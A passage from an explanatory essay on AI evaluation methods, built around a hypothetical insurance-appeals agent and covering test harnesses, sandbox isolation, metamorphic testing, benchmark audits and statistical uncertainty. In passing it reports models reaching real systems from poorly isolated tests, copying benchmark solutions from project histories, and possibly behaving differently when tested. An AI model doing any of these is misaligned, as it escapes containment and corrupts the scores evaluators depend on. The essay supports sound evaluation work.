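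The scorer compares the decision with the target. An exact match is enough for "uphold" or "overturn", but testers who also want to score the agent's reasons will probably need a model judge. Inspect's standard model graders use the model under test unless the tester names another, so a careless tester could have the same model produce the reasons and grade them.

Inspect also writes a log of each case, which testers can open in a viewer. The log can show whether the agent refused an appeal because it misread a clause or because the database search failed. Harnesses also have bugs. The UK AI Security Institute has fixed one that left out some cases when users read a log, and another that let an agent's commands go unrecorded. Engineers can catch some of these faults with dummy agents. A dummy that always gives the answer in the key should score 400 out of 400, and one that always gives the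 opposite should score zero.

### Keeping the test away from the real world

In 2026, misconfigured test environments let AI models reach the systems of real organisations during evaluations. Isolation used to matter mainly for keeping results clean, but an evaluator who fails to isolate a test properly can now harm people who have nothing to do with it.

Evaluators should isolate the environment from live systems, as Singapore AISI advises, but the agent still needs its usual tools. For the insurance agent, engineers could build a copy of the payment system that accepts the same commands and returns the same messages without moving money. But if someone leaves a live password in a configuration file, a test decision could still trigger a real payment or send a refusal letter to a real customer. A sandbox also isolates only what runs inside it, so if the harness runs the payment tool on its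 own machine, the tool has that machine's network access.

Engineers should try to reach an outside system from the test environment before they run the agent there. UK AI Security Institute documentation describes rules for approving an agent's tool calls before they run. Having a person approve every call is slow over 400 cases, but testers could require it only for the few tools that can do damage.

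### What software testing contributes

Software engineers distinguish verification, which checks that a product meets its specification, from validation, which checks that it meets the needs of the people who will use it. If the specification says that every refusal must cite a clause, a program can verify that each one does. Validation includes finding out whether customers understand the refusals, and an agent that passes verification on all 400 cases can still fail it.

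Engineers repeat regression tests after every change to confirm that whatever worked before still works. These tests are especially useful for AI systems, because a supplier can update the model behind the agent while the insurer's own code stays the same. The insurer should compare individual cases as well as totals, because a new version could score the same 82% as the old one while failing 30 appeals that the old version got right and correcting 30 others.

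Coverage is the share of a program that the tests have exercised. If a conventional claims program has a branch for lapsed policies and no test includes one, a coverage tool will flag the untested branch. A neural network has no such branches, so researchers have proposed substitutes such as neuron coverage, the proportion of neurons whose output exceeds a threshold during testing. Dussa-Zieger, Reid and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Tester AI Testing Syllabus*, warn that high coverage doesn't guarantee good performance on new inputs, because a network can learn misleading correlations and activate the right neurons for the wrong reasons. Testers of the insurance agent would probably do better to list the situations it may meet, such as a lapsed policy, a missing doctor's letter or a database that doesn't respond, and check that the 400 cases include each of them.

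### The oracle problem

In software testing, an oracle is any means of checking whether an output is correct. For a program that adds up invoices, the oracle is arithmetic. The survey *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026) describes the "oracle problem", in which the right output may be unknown, ambiguous or too expensive to obtain. The insurer has this problem with any appeal that its adjusters haven't labelled, and with any labelled appeal on which they disagree.

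Chen, Cheung and Yiu proposed a way round it in 1998, in a technical report called *Metamorphic Testing*. Their method compares the outputs for related inputs, so the tester doesn't need to know the right output for any of them. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, write such a relation as an implication, which for two inputs is:

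R_i(x₁, x₂) ⇒ R_o(f(x₁), f(x₂))

Here x₁ and x₂ are two inputs and f is the system. If the relation R_i holds between the inputs, R_o should hold between the outputs. For the insurance agent, R_i could be "the two appeals are identical except for the customer's name", and R_o would be "the two decisions are the same". If the agent pays Emily Clarke and refuses Fatima Begum on the same facts, at least one decision is wrong, and the testers know this without asking an adjuster.

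For this test, a program copies an appeal and replaces the name in the letter, the policy, the claim and the medical records. If it misses one document, the names won't match, and the agent may reasonably treat the appeal as a mix-up of two files. The harness then runs both versions and flags any pair with different decisions. The 400 cases give 400 pairs, and the same program can produce pairs from any number of unlabelled appeals. The check for construct validity described earlier, in which testers rewrite the letters clumsily and expect the same decisions, is also a metamorphic test.

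An agent that upholds every refusal would pass all of these checks, so testers also need relations in which the output changes. If they move the date of a storm to a week after the policy expired, a payment should become a refusal. If they raise the excess (the part of a loss the customer pays) by £100, the payment should never go up. But the agent could still misread a clause in the same way for every customer, and none of these relations would reveal it.

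Cho and his co-authors collected 191 metamorphic relations from earlier research, including name substitution, and ran about 560,000 tests of 36 of them on GPT-4, Llama 3 and Hermes 2. On average, the models violated a relation in 18% of tests. The researchers checked 937 violations by hand and found that only about 60% were genuine faults. Terragni (2026) explains in *From Untestable to Testable* that a violation may not be a fault, because a paraphrase can accidentally change the meaning and two different answers can both be acceptable. Tests with human labels found more faults overall, but metamorphic tests found 11% of the failures that the labelled tests missed.

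These models are old, so the 18% figure is weak evidence about current ones. The false alarms are more likely to persist, because they come mainly from the ambiguity of language. A name swap with a two-way decision should produce fewer than a paraphrase with a free-text answer, but someone should still read the flagged pairs before accusing the agent of discrimination.

### Where the tradition breaks down

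Conventional testers generally expect the same input to produce the same output, so one failed test indicates a bug. An AI agent may uphold a refusal in one run and overturn it in the next. If it overturns a particular refusal in 90% of runs, two runs of the same appeal will differ 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18% of the time, even when the name is unchanged. Testers therefore need to repeat the unchanged appeals and see whether changing the name changes the decision more often than repetition alone does. Cho and colleagues found this variation was not a major concern in their experiments, but they tested models on single language tasks. An agent that takes 20 steps has many more points at which two runs can diverge.

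Nobody can write a full specification for the agent, because deciding appeals correctly under the policy depends on law, regulation and the practice of experienced adjusters, much of which is not written down. When the agent fails, engineers may have no line of code to correct. Terragni points out that they can change the prompt or filter the outputs, but that the cause may lie in the model's billions of parameters. After any such change, they have to rerun the regression tests, because a new prompt that fixes medical appeals may make the agent worse at storm claims.

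Errors also compound over a long task. If an agent gets each step right 98% of the time, the steps are independent and any mistake ruins the result, its chance of completing 20 steps is 0.98²⁰, or about 67%. At 99% per step the chance rises to 82%, and the agent would need about 99.7% per step to reach 95% overall. Real agents don't fit these assumptions exactly. They can notice a failed search and repeat it, but a misreading at the second step can make every later step worse. Engineers who test each tool separately still have to test the whole appeal from start to finish. Singapore AISI suggests scoring intermediate milestones as well, which would show where the agent tends to fail.

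### OpenAI's audits of coding benchmarks

Programming ought to be the easiest field for engineers to test, since they are the subject experts and a program can run the solution. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 problems from 12 open-source Python projects. For each problem, a model receives a description of a bug or missing feature and the code from before the project's developers addressed it. Hidden tests then check whether the model's solution works and whether it breaks existing behavior. OpenAI created the set in 2024 by having software engineers review 1,699 problems, with three engineers per problem, and removing the flawed ones.

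OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that at least 59.4% of the 138 problems in a new audit still had flawed tests or descriptions. OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, then audited that too. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, it estimated that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's public tasks were broken, and withdrew its recommendation.

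| | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-Bench Pro, public tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 500 problems | 731 tasks |
| Selection for the audit | 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model didn't consistently solve in 64 runs | 286 tasks that an automated filter flagged |
| Reviewers | At least six engineers per problem | AI agents with a researcher making the final judgement; separately, five engineers per task |
| Faulty items | 59.4% of the 138 | 200 (agents and researcher) or 249 (engineers) |
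| Share of the whole set | At least 16% | 27.4% or 34.1% |

The 59.4% applies only to the problems OpenAI selected, not to all 500. OpenAI selected problems that a strong model kept failing, and a flawed test is one reason a strong model fails. This selection would miss tests so lenient that wrong solutions always pass. On SWE-Bench Pro, OpenAI reviewed only the tasks its filter had flagged, so it may have missed faults in the other 445.

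The most common fault in the first audit was a test that required a detail missing from the problem description. In one problem, the hidden tests import a function called "get_annotation", so a correct solution that gives the function another name fails. Other tests checked for work outside the description. For example, one description covers a single fault in a mathematical function, but the tests also check that two others are fixed. The insurer's harness would make the first kind of mistake if it rejected a correct decision because the agent wrote "refusal overturned" instead of "overturn".

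Models can pass such tests if they have memorized the original solution. OpenAI found that its GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that the auditors considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter that the description left out, and the model's reasoning included the software version that had introduced it. OpenAI also got models from Anthropic and Google to reproduce details of some of the original fixes.

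Lenient tests also raise scores. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, posted on the forum LessWrong a day after OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro, describes an audit of 100 random problems. The most common fault was tests that barely checked the required function. This helps explain how the best pass rate on the public tasks could reach 80.3% when about 30% of them were broken. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* adds that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes. The models could do this because they were not isolated from those records.

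OpenAI conducted both audits and sells models that these benchmarks rank. A finding that tests reject correct work makes its models' failures look less serious. But OpenAI published evidence against its own model's score and retracted its earlier advice, and the LessWrong audit also found serious faults in SWE-Bench Pro. The general conclusion seems sound, though the exact percentages depend on what reviewers count as a fault. On SWE-Bench Pro, the two groups of reviewers differed by 49 tasks.

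OpenAI traces many of the faults to the origin of the tests. Developers wrote the tests to check one particular change to their own project, and benchmark builders later used them to judge any solution a model might write. The tests ran as the developers intended, but they were a poor measure of whether a different solution worked.

### What testers' bodies teach

The International Software Testing Qualifications Board (ISTQB), which sets syllabuses and exams for testers worldwide, released a new version of its AI testing certificate in April 2026. It removed the material on using AI to test other software, added generative AI and red-teaming, and cut the recommended training from four days to three. Candidates must already hold ISTQB's foundation certificate in software testing, according to *CT-AI Version 2.0*.

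The course takes 19 and a half hours, about a third of it on machine learning itself. Candidates learn to derive metamorphic tests for a given scenario and practise on a real system. They also study the oracle problem, biased data, red-teaming and how to detect when a system's inputs have changed since its training. The course covers statistics more lightly. Dussa-Zieger and colleagues explain why a tester might need 601 cases for a margin of error of four percentage points, but candidates don't have to calculate such figures in the exam. No section heading in the syllabus mentions agents or sandboxes, so the certificate is weak evidence that its holder could build a safe test of the insurance agent. The certificate is also voluntary, and an American attempt to license software engineers attracted few candidates.

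BCS, the Chartered Institute for IT in Britain, likewise tells testers to learn more statistics and to understand how developers build machine-learning systems. It also describes a mistake that testers are well placed to catch. Data scientists may test a model extensively but not repeat the tests after engineers connect it to the rest of the software, where ordinary coding bugs can invalidate the earlier results. For example, if the insurer's document reader drops the last page of every policy, a good score on complete policies no longer shows how well the agent will work for customers.

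Tariq King, head of the testing company Test IO, argues in an article for EuroSTAR, a software-testing conference, that AI systems are for now too complex and changeable to test through automation alone. He recommends that people score outputs against a detailed rubric, and that testers compare those scores with a model judge's. His company sells human testing, but his advice fits the coding audits, where people needed several rounds of review to catch the faults.

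### Whether engineers should lead

The best argument for putting engineers in charge is that building the test takes most of the labour, and the share is larger when the test is of an agent. A test of short factual questions may need only a few lines of Inspect code. The insurance agent needs a working copy of the claims database, a simulated payment system, a clean start for every case and logs detailed enough to explain a failure. Mistakes in any of these can look like mistakes by the agent, and someone who can't read the logs can't tell the difference. Apollo Research considers competent research engineering almost certainly necessary even for evaluators who specialise in research.

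But an engineer can build all of this correctly and still score the wrong thing. SWE-bench Verified had working code, subject experts and three reviewers for every problem, and its tests still rejected correct solutions. Apollo Research itself expects that some of the most important evidence about safety could come from a few experiments, designed after weeks or months of thought to answer exactly the right question.

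The hours spent on code may also become a weaker reason to put engineers in charge as AI does more of the building. Inspect's developers already offer a plugin that teaches coding agents to monitor evaluations and read their logs, and OpenAI used AI agents to investigate broken tasks. Someone must still be able to judge whether the code is sound, and a harness written by AI may need more checking because no person has thought through every line.

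Engineers therefore have a strong claim to decide whether a test ran properly, and they should be able to stop one that isn't safely isolated. Their claim to interpret the score is weaker. Data scientists complain that engineers too often report a figure such as 82% without saying how far off it could be.

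## Estimating uncertainty: statistics and data science

A statistician treats the insurer's 400 appeals as a sample of all the appeals the agent might have to decide. A different sample would contain a different mix of easy and hard cases, so the score would change even if the agent didn't. If the insurer's own staff decide 79% of such appeals correctly, the agent's three-point lead may be due to chance.

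### The standard error of a pass rate

Give each correct decision a score of 1 and each wrong one a score of 0. If the agent is right with probability p, the average score is p. A correct decision lies 1 − p above that average and a wrong one lies p below it. The variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean, is therefore:

p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p)

The variances of independent results add up, so the number of correct decisions in n cases has a variance of np(1 − p). The pass rate is that number divided by n, which divides the variance by n². Its square root is the standard error (SE), the typical distance between the measured pass rate and the true one:

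SE = √(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.82 × 0.18/400) = 0.0192, or 1.92 points

Averages of many independent results roughly follow a bell curve, and 95% of a bell curve lies within 1.96 standard errors of its centre. The agent's standard error is 1.92 percentage points, so its 95% interval extends about 3.8 points either side of 82%, from 78.2% to 85.8%. If the testers repeated the exercise many times with fresh appeals, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate. Halving the width of the interval takes four times as many cases.

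In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024), a researcher at Anthropic, urged developers of language models to print a standard error beside every score, which they rarely did at the time. Miller observed that they usually put the highest score in bold without necessarily testing whether its lead was statistically significant.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that the usual confidence intervals, which assume a bell curve, are often far too narrow for tests with fewer than a few hundred cases. If the insurance agent decides all 20 medical appeals correctly, p(1 − p) is zero and the formula gives an interval of 100% ± 0. But an agent that is right 90% of the time would also get all 20 right about one time in eight.

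### Ten cases per policy

The ±3.8 points also depend on the 400 results being independent, and cases under one policy share its wording. Let ρ (rho) be the correlation between the results of two cases under the same policy, and m the number of cases per policy. The variance of a policy's total is then the sum of m separate variances, plus ρ times the variance for each of the m(m − 1) ordered pairs of cases. Compared with independent cases, the variance is larger by a factor that survey statisticians call the design effect:

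design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ = 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7

With a correlation of 0.3, the standard error grows by a factor of √3.7, or about 1.92, and the interval widens to about ±7.2 points. The 400 cases contain as much information as about 108 independent ones. The insurer could get back to ±3.8 points with ten cases from each of 148 policies, or with one case from each of 400 policies.

The 0.3 is an assumption, and real benchmarks vary widely. Miller found that the correct standard error was three times the simple one on DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, but only 1.1 times on another reading test. In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) measured correlations of about 0.74 between variants of the same school mathematics question and about 0.04 between SWE-bench Verified tasks from the same software project. The table applies those values to the insurance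 test.

| Correlation within groups | Source of the value | Design effect | Equivalent independent cases | 95% interval around 82% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Independent cases | 1 | 400 | ±3.8 points |
| 0.037 | Coding tasks from one project | 1.33 | 300 | ±4.3 points |
| 0.3 | Assumption for the insurer | 3.7 | 108 | ±7.2 points |
| 0.74 | Variants of one mathematics question | 7.66 | 52 | ±10.4 points |

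Qiu also tested the effect of ignoring the grouping by repeatedly drawing 100 mathematics problems, ten variants of each of ten questions. The 95% confidence intervals that treated the problems as independent contained the true score only 51% of the time. Widening them using a design effect estimated from other questions raised this to at least 93%. The correction worked less well for a different score, the chance of solving a problem at least once in 16 attempts. On the coding benchmark, results from ten earlier systems were enough to predict the precision of a test of a typical new one, so the insurer could probably estimate its own ρ from an agent it has already tested.

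The right interval also depends on what the insurer wants to know. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) distinguishes "benchmark accuracy", the score on a fixed set of questions, from "generalized accuracy", the expected score on all similar questions. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published in February 2026, notes that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. If the insurer cares only about these 400 appeals, the remaining uncertainty comes from the agent deciding differently from one run to the next. In a middle case, where the 40 policies are all that the insurer sells and each produces about the same number of appeals, the choice of policies adds no uncertainty and the interval shrinks to about ±3 points.

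Running every appeal several times reduces the variation between runs but not the variation between appeals. In one of Miller's examples, collecting six answers per question instead of one cut the variance by five-ninths, and collecting more could never cut it by more than two-thirds. Testers who run 400 appeals ten times each should therefore average the ten results for each appeal and count 400 cases, not 4,000.

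### Comparing two agents

Suppose a rival agent scores 85% on the same 400 cases. If the insurer had tested the two agents on separate sets of independent cases, the interval for the difference would be about ±5.1 points, and a three-point lead would mean little. Because both agents decided the same appeals, the insurer can do better by comparing them case by case. It records a difference d of +1 where only the rival is right, −1 where only the first agent is right, and 0 where they do equally well. The standard error of the average difference is:

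SE = √(Var(d)/n)

If the rival alone is right in 20 cases and the first agent alone in eight, the interval for the rival's lead is ±2.6 points, or from 0.4 to 5.6 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Pairing helps because a hard appeal tends to lower both agents' scores, and subtracting one score from the other removes that shared effect. But the differences can also cluster by policy. If most of the rival's 20 wins come from two policies, the evidence is much weaker than this calculation suggests.

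Statistical power is the probability that a test will detect a difference of a given size if the difference is real. Miller gives a formula for the number of cases needed, which in its simplest form is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × Var(d)/δ²

Here δ is the smallest difference worth detecting. The 1.96 sets the rate of false alarms at 5%, and the 0.84 sets the power at 80%. With the disagreements above, Var(d) is about 0.069, and the insurer would need roughly 600 independent cases to detect a three-point difference. With 400, it would miss a real difference of that size more than a third of the time, so finding no significant difference would give it little reason to call the agents equally good. Miller's own example, in which the differences vary more, requires 969 questions, and he concludes that new evaluations should contain at least 1,000.

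### Correcting a model judge

Even a large sample gives the wrong answer if the scoring is biased. Suppose a model judge, rather than the adjusters' answer key, produced the 82%. Adjusters check some of its verdicts and find that it passes 95% of right decisions, but also 40% of wrong ones. If θ is the agent's true rate of correct decisions, the judge's pass rate is:

0.82 = 0.95θ + 0.40(1 − θ)

0.82 = 0.40 + 0.55θ

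θ = (0.82 − 0.40)/0.55 = 0.76

In terms of the 400 cases, about 305 decisions are right and the judge passes 290 of them. It also passes 38 of the 95 wrong ones, which makes 328. Rogan and Gladen published the general version of this correction in 1978, and Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to language models:

θ = (p + q₀ − 1)/(q₀ + q₁ − 1)

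Here p is the judge's pass rate, q₁ is the share of right answers it passes (0.95), and q₀ is the share of wrong answers it rejects (0.60). With this judge, the pass rate is too high for any agent whose true rate is below about 89% and too low for any agent above that, so a perfect agent would score 95%.

The correction also widens the interval, because dividing by 0.55 magnifies the sampling error. Even if the insurer knew the judge's error rates exactly, ±3.8 points would become ±6.8. If the rates came from adjusters' labels on 100 right and 100 wrong decisions, a formula from Lee and colleagues gives about ±10 points. Applying a design effect of 3.7 to the test cases widens this to about ±15, so the true rate could be from 61% to 91%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when the judge can barely tell right answers from wrong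 ones. For a judge that passed 95% of right answers and 85% of wrong ones, the divisor would be 0.10, so a one-point change in the reported score would move the corrected score by ten points.

Finding enough wrong decisions to label may be difficult. If only 24% of the agent's decisions are wrong, adjusters would have to read more than 400 to find 100 wrong ones, which removes most of the reason for using a judge. The insurer could instead reuse labels from an older, weaker agent, but only if the judge errs equally often on both agents' decisions. The insurer would have to check that first, because researchers have found that model judges favour longer answers and answers written by the same model as the judge.

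Few evaluators seem to do this. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), which introduces a software package for the purpose, describes the usual practice as either reporting no uncertainty or running statistics on the judge's raw scores.

### Statistical models for small and uneven tests

Agent tests rarely have 1,000 cases, because a single task can cost hundreds of dollars to run. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, argues that Miller's methods are a good start but need more data than many agent evaluations provide. Its framework instead uses a hierarchical Bayesian model, which starts from a stated range of plausible values and updates it with the results. The model estimates the agent's performance on each group of tasks and overall at the same time, so results from one group inform the estimates for the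 others.

Statisticians call this partial pooling. Suppose the insurance agent gets four of ten cases right under one policy, compared with 82% overall. Those ten cases alone would give an estimate of 40% for that policy. A simple hierarchical model with a within-policy correlation of 0.3 would put it at about 48%, because part of the poor result is probably bad luck. If a policy had only two cases and the agent failed both, the model's estimate would be 44% rather than zero.

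Luettgau and colleagues demonstrate the method on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which scored about 47% on 1,257 coding questions and 84% on 6,768 reasoning questions. A plain average over all the questions is about 78%, because most of them test reasoning. The hierarchical model estimates overall performance as midway between the two scores. This is sensible if coding and reasoning matter equally, but the right weights depend on what the evaluator wants to measure, even with a more sophisticated model.

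One of their rules, which treats two models as equivalent if one model's interval lies entirely inside the other's, seems unsafe. With only five appeals in the test, an agent's interval could run from 35% to 95%, which would contain almost any other agent's interval. Two months later, the Institute published a better rule in *Skewed Score* (Dubois, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), its framework for model judges. The paper suggests deciding in advance what range of differences is too small to matter, and claiming equivalence only if the whole interval for the difference falls within that range.

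The judge framework puts the grader and the AI model being tested into one statistical model. An insurer could use it to estimate in a single analysis which agent is better, whether the judge is stricter than the adjusters, and whether the judge favours long letters or a particular agent. Dubois and colleagues illustrate the method with simulated data, so their examples don't show how biased real judges are.

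NIST's 2026 report recommends a closely related technique, generalized linear mixed models, which separate the variation between questions from the variation between runs. NIST tested 22 models on three benchmarks and found that this technique often gave narrower intervals than simpler methods but required more assumptions. It also showed differences that averages hide. One set of models scored about 83% on both a table-reading task and a logic task, but their answers to any one logic question were less consistent. Similarly, the insurer could learn whether the agent always fails the same appeals or fails different ones each time, since these problems need different fixes. A separate NIST draft on benchmark practice advises reporting confidence intervals or standard errors, according to the trade news site ExecutiveGov.

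### METR's revised time horizons

The choice of statistical model can change a result substantially. METR defines an AI model's time horizon as the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. METR estimates it by fitting an S-shaped curve like those of item response theory, with human time as the measure of difficulty. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains that the software had included a penalty that made every curve slightly too flat. For the strongest models, a flatter curve falls to 50% at a longer task length. When METR corrected the mistake in March 2026, the time horizons of recent models fell by up to 20%.

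Other choices could have changed the results more. Claude Opus 4.6, then the top model on this measure, had a time horizon of about 12 hours. When METR changed the data so that the model succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes, the estimate fell to nine hours, even though the altered results were better than the real ones. The curve is fitted on the assumption that success on very short tasks is almost certain, so a few careless failures there flatten it and raise the estimate at the long end, where there were no tasks over 30 hours to constrain it. Leaving out the publicly available tasks cut the estimate to just over seven hours.

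METR considers the selection of tasks the largest source of uncertainty, often a factor of two in either direction. The human times are also uncertain. METR estimates that 80% of individual timings fall within a factor of three of the true length, and it has itself measured human times for only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more. The reasonable alternatives that METR tried mostly lowered recent estimates but kept them inside the published intervals. One of the original study's main authors had already complained in January that many people overstate the precision of the measure. The 20% correction is small beside the roughly sixfold growth in time horizons that he reported over nine months, so it barely changes the general trend. It matters much more when comparing two recent models with similar scores.

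### The data scientist's complaint

In *The Revenge of the Data Scientist*, an article based on a conference talk, Hamel Husain argues that teams building AI products keep making mistakes that data scientists learned to avoid years ago. Companies can now add a language model to a product without hiring anyone who has trained one, and he thinks they lost the specialists' knowledge of testing as a result. He describes five pitfalls and attributes them to a lack of data science fundamentals.

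| Pitfall | How the insurer might fall into it | Missing fundamental |
|---|---|---|
| Generic metrics | Rates the agent's "helpfulness" instead of counting misread exclusions | Exploratory data analysis |
| Unverified judges | Trusts a model judge that nobody has compared with adjusters | Model evaluation |
| Bad experimental design | Asks a language model to invent 50 appeals instead of starting from real ones | Experimental design |
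| Bad data and labels | Sends the answer key to people who don't know insurance | Data collection |
| Automating too much | Lets a model decide what counts as a good decision | Monitoring in production |

The last pairing is loose, since a team can watch a product in use and still automate its judgement. Husain's advice on judges is more precise. He would treat a judge like any other classifier, with human labels divided into one set for examples, another for improving the judge's prompt and a third for the final check. He also warns against reporting only the judge's accuracy, because if the agent invents a clause in 5% of its letters, a judge that passes every letter is still 95% accurate.

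Husain adds that people often discover what they want only while grading outputs, which researchers call "criteria drift". The calculations above, however, assume a fixed scoring rule. If adjusters revise the rule after seeing where the agent fails, the cases that prompted the revision no longer provide an unbiased test of the new rule. The insurer could let adjusters refine the rule on one set of appeals and keep another set unseen until the rule is final.

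Husain draws his evidence from his own experience and gives no count of how often each mistake occurs. Bean and colleagues' review supports part of his complaint, since few of the benchmarks it covered reported uncertainty. But a social scientist could argue that choosing metrics belongs to social science, and the labeling needs an adjuster. Husain makes a stronger case that a team needs these skills than that data scientists should lead it.

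### The AI phronestician

In the magazine *Significance*, members of the Royal Statistical Society's AI Task Force go further and propose a new job, the "AI phronestician", named after phronesis, Aristotle's term for practical wisdom. They compare the role to that of a dispensing pharmacist. The phronestician would combine statistics, computer science, information governance and data ethics, and would evaluate models during development, before release and in use. Their main argument is that no existing job has this combination of duties, so responsibility is split among several people and models may escape proper scrutiny.

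The Task Force members list four challenges for the role: measuring the right things, understanding wider risks, monitoring systems after release and helping to make regulation work. Statisticians are well qualified for the statistical part of measurement and much of the monitoring. Understanding how an insurance agent might harm customers, or what the law requires, calls for other training. The article asserts that statisticians and data scientists are "uniquely positioned" to form the foundation of the profession, but it doesn't compare them with psychometricians, auditors or test engineers. It also doesn't set out a course of study or an exam. The concern about diluted responsibility is reasonable, though an insurer could also address it by making one person in a mixed team accountable.

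### What a narrow interval can't cover

With 40,000 independent appeals, the interval around 82% would shrink to less than half a percentage point on either side, but it would be just as narrow if the answer key wrongly rejected every valid travel claim. The standard error measures chance variation between samples, not faults that affect every sample alike, which physicists call systematic errors. *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science*, a post by Keller, Steed and Bergman from NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, observes that many evaluations don't precisely state what they measured, let alone whether the measurement is valid. In such cases, a better interval may even do harm if it makes an invalid score look scientific.

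Open-ended agents cause a different problem, because nobody has a list of all the tasks they might attempt. Miller asks evaluators to suppose that their questions come at random from a vast, unseen population. The insurer can come close to this by drawing appeals at random from its files, but METR has no equivalent files to draw from. It calculates its intervals by resampling the tasks it has, which can't account for kinds of work that the suite leaves out. Even the insurer's population may change once the agent is in use. If customers learn that the agent gives great weight to doctors' letters, more of them will send one, and the 400 old appeals will no longer represent the new ones.

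Rare failures are also easy to miss. If one decision in 1,000 triggers an unauthorised payment, testers have a 67% chance of seeing no such payment in 400 independent cases. Red-teamers may find the failure sooner because they look for it deliberately.

Statisticians should take part from the start, even though these limits weaken their claim to run the whole evaluation. They often arrive after the test, when they can only report that the interval is too wide. The insurer would gain more by agreeing a rule with them beforehand, such as buying the agent only if the lower end of its interval is above the staff's 79%. With a within-policy correlation of 0.3, a score of 82% on the planned test would fail that rule, because its interval starts at about 75%. For the same score to pass, the test would need ten cases from each of about 233 policies, or one case from each of 630. A statistician could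 calculate this before the adjusters label any appeals.

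## Explaining behaviour: neuroscience and the study of minds

A statistician can estimate how far 82% may be from the agent's true rate, but not explain how the agent reaches its decisions. The insurer needs that explanation to predict how the agent will handle appeals outside the test. An agent that applies policy wording to facts should cope with a new policy. But an agent could also get the same score by using a shortcut, memorising outcomes or behaving differently in tests.

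### Clever Hans and the control experiment

Psychologists faced this problem with a German horse called Clever Hans, as Melanie Mitchell recounts in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, an essay based on her keynote at the NeurIPS 2025 machine-learning conference. Hans answered questions by tapping his hoof, and seemed able to do arithmetic, read clocks and identify composers. Sceptics suspected that his trainer was signalling to him, but Hans also answered correctly when the trainer was away. An official study concluded in 1904 that his abilities were genuine.

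The psychologist Oscar Pfungst then varied what the questioner knew and what the horse could see. Hans failed when he couldn't see the questioner's face or when the questioner didn't know the answer. By 1907 Pfungst had worked out that Hans was watching for small, involuntary changes in the questioner's expression that signalled when to stop tapping. Testing Hans without his trainer had ruled out only one explanation, and finding the right one took different controls.

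Testers of the insurance agent can use the same method. Suppose the 400 files come from the insurer's archive, and the files of successful appeals still contain a payment reference. The testers could delete the policy wording and the customer's account of the loss, leaving only the administrative details. If the agent still does better than it would by always giving the most common answer, something in those details reveals the outcome.

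### Methods from the study of babies and animals

Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, wants AI evaluators to learn from researchers who study babies and animals, because these subjects can't explain themselves. Her first principle is that evaluators should distrust their tendency to see human qualities in nonhumans. A monkey's smile looks happy to us but signals terror, and an exam that measures legal skill in people may measure something else in a language model. Her second principle is that evaluators should doubt every hypothesis, including their own, and design controls that test alternative explanations. She considers this perhaps the most important principle and says AI evaluators largely ignore it.

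She gives an example from research on infants. In 2007 researchers showed infants one puppet that helped a climber up a hill and another that pushed the climber down. Almost all the infants reached for the helper, so the researchers concluded that infants prefer helpful behaviour. In 2012 another group noticed that the climber bounced at the top of the hill only in the helping scene. When they made it bounce in both scenes, infants chose each puppet about half the time. The original study's first author challenged this result in 2015, and in 2024 a replication across 37 laboratories found no significant preference for the helper. AI evaluators can't wait 17 years for an answer, but they can run a new control on a model much faster than researchers can recruit infants.

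Mitchell's other principles are to vary the test items, investigate the mechanism behind a result, separate performance from competence, and analyse errors and publish negative results. She and Martha Lewis varied the items to check a claim that GPT-3 matched people at analogies such as "If abc changes to abd, what does pqrs change to?" They put the letters of the alphabet in a new order and asked again. People did about as well as before, but the GPT models did much worse.

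Performance is what a subject does on a test, and competence is the ability the test is supposed to reveal. A baby who doesn't look for a hidden toy may know that the toy still exists but be unable to coordinate the search. Similarly, the insurance agent may understand an exclusion clause but fail the case because it can't open a scanned document. The insurer would then want to fix the document reader, whereas an agent that misunderstood the clause might need replacing.

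### Right answers from the wrong rule

Mitchell's group tested both distinctions on ConceptARC, a set of 480 visual puzzles covering 16 simple concepts, such as "inside and outside". Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second and apply it to a new grid. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 on these puzzles with those of human participants.

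The researchers asked each model to state its rule as well as draw the new grid. They judged whether the rule used the intended concept, used another pattern that happened to fit the examples, or didn't fit the examples at all. When the puzzles came as text, with a number for each colour, o3 solved 75.6% of them, and people solved 73.0%. But about 27% of o3's correct answers came with an unintended or incorrect rule, compared with about 7% of people's.

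In one puzzle, the intended rule was to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini proposed sorting the shapes by size and then by the number that stood for their colour, although those numbers were arbitrary. Its rule fitted the examples but produced the wrong answer on the new grid. When the puzzles were presented as images instead of text, the scores understated how often the models found the intended rule. o3 stated the intended rule for 40.0% of the puzzles but solved only 29.2%, and the models often misjudged the size of the grid.

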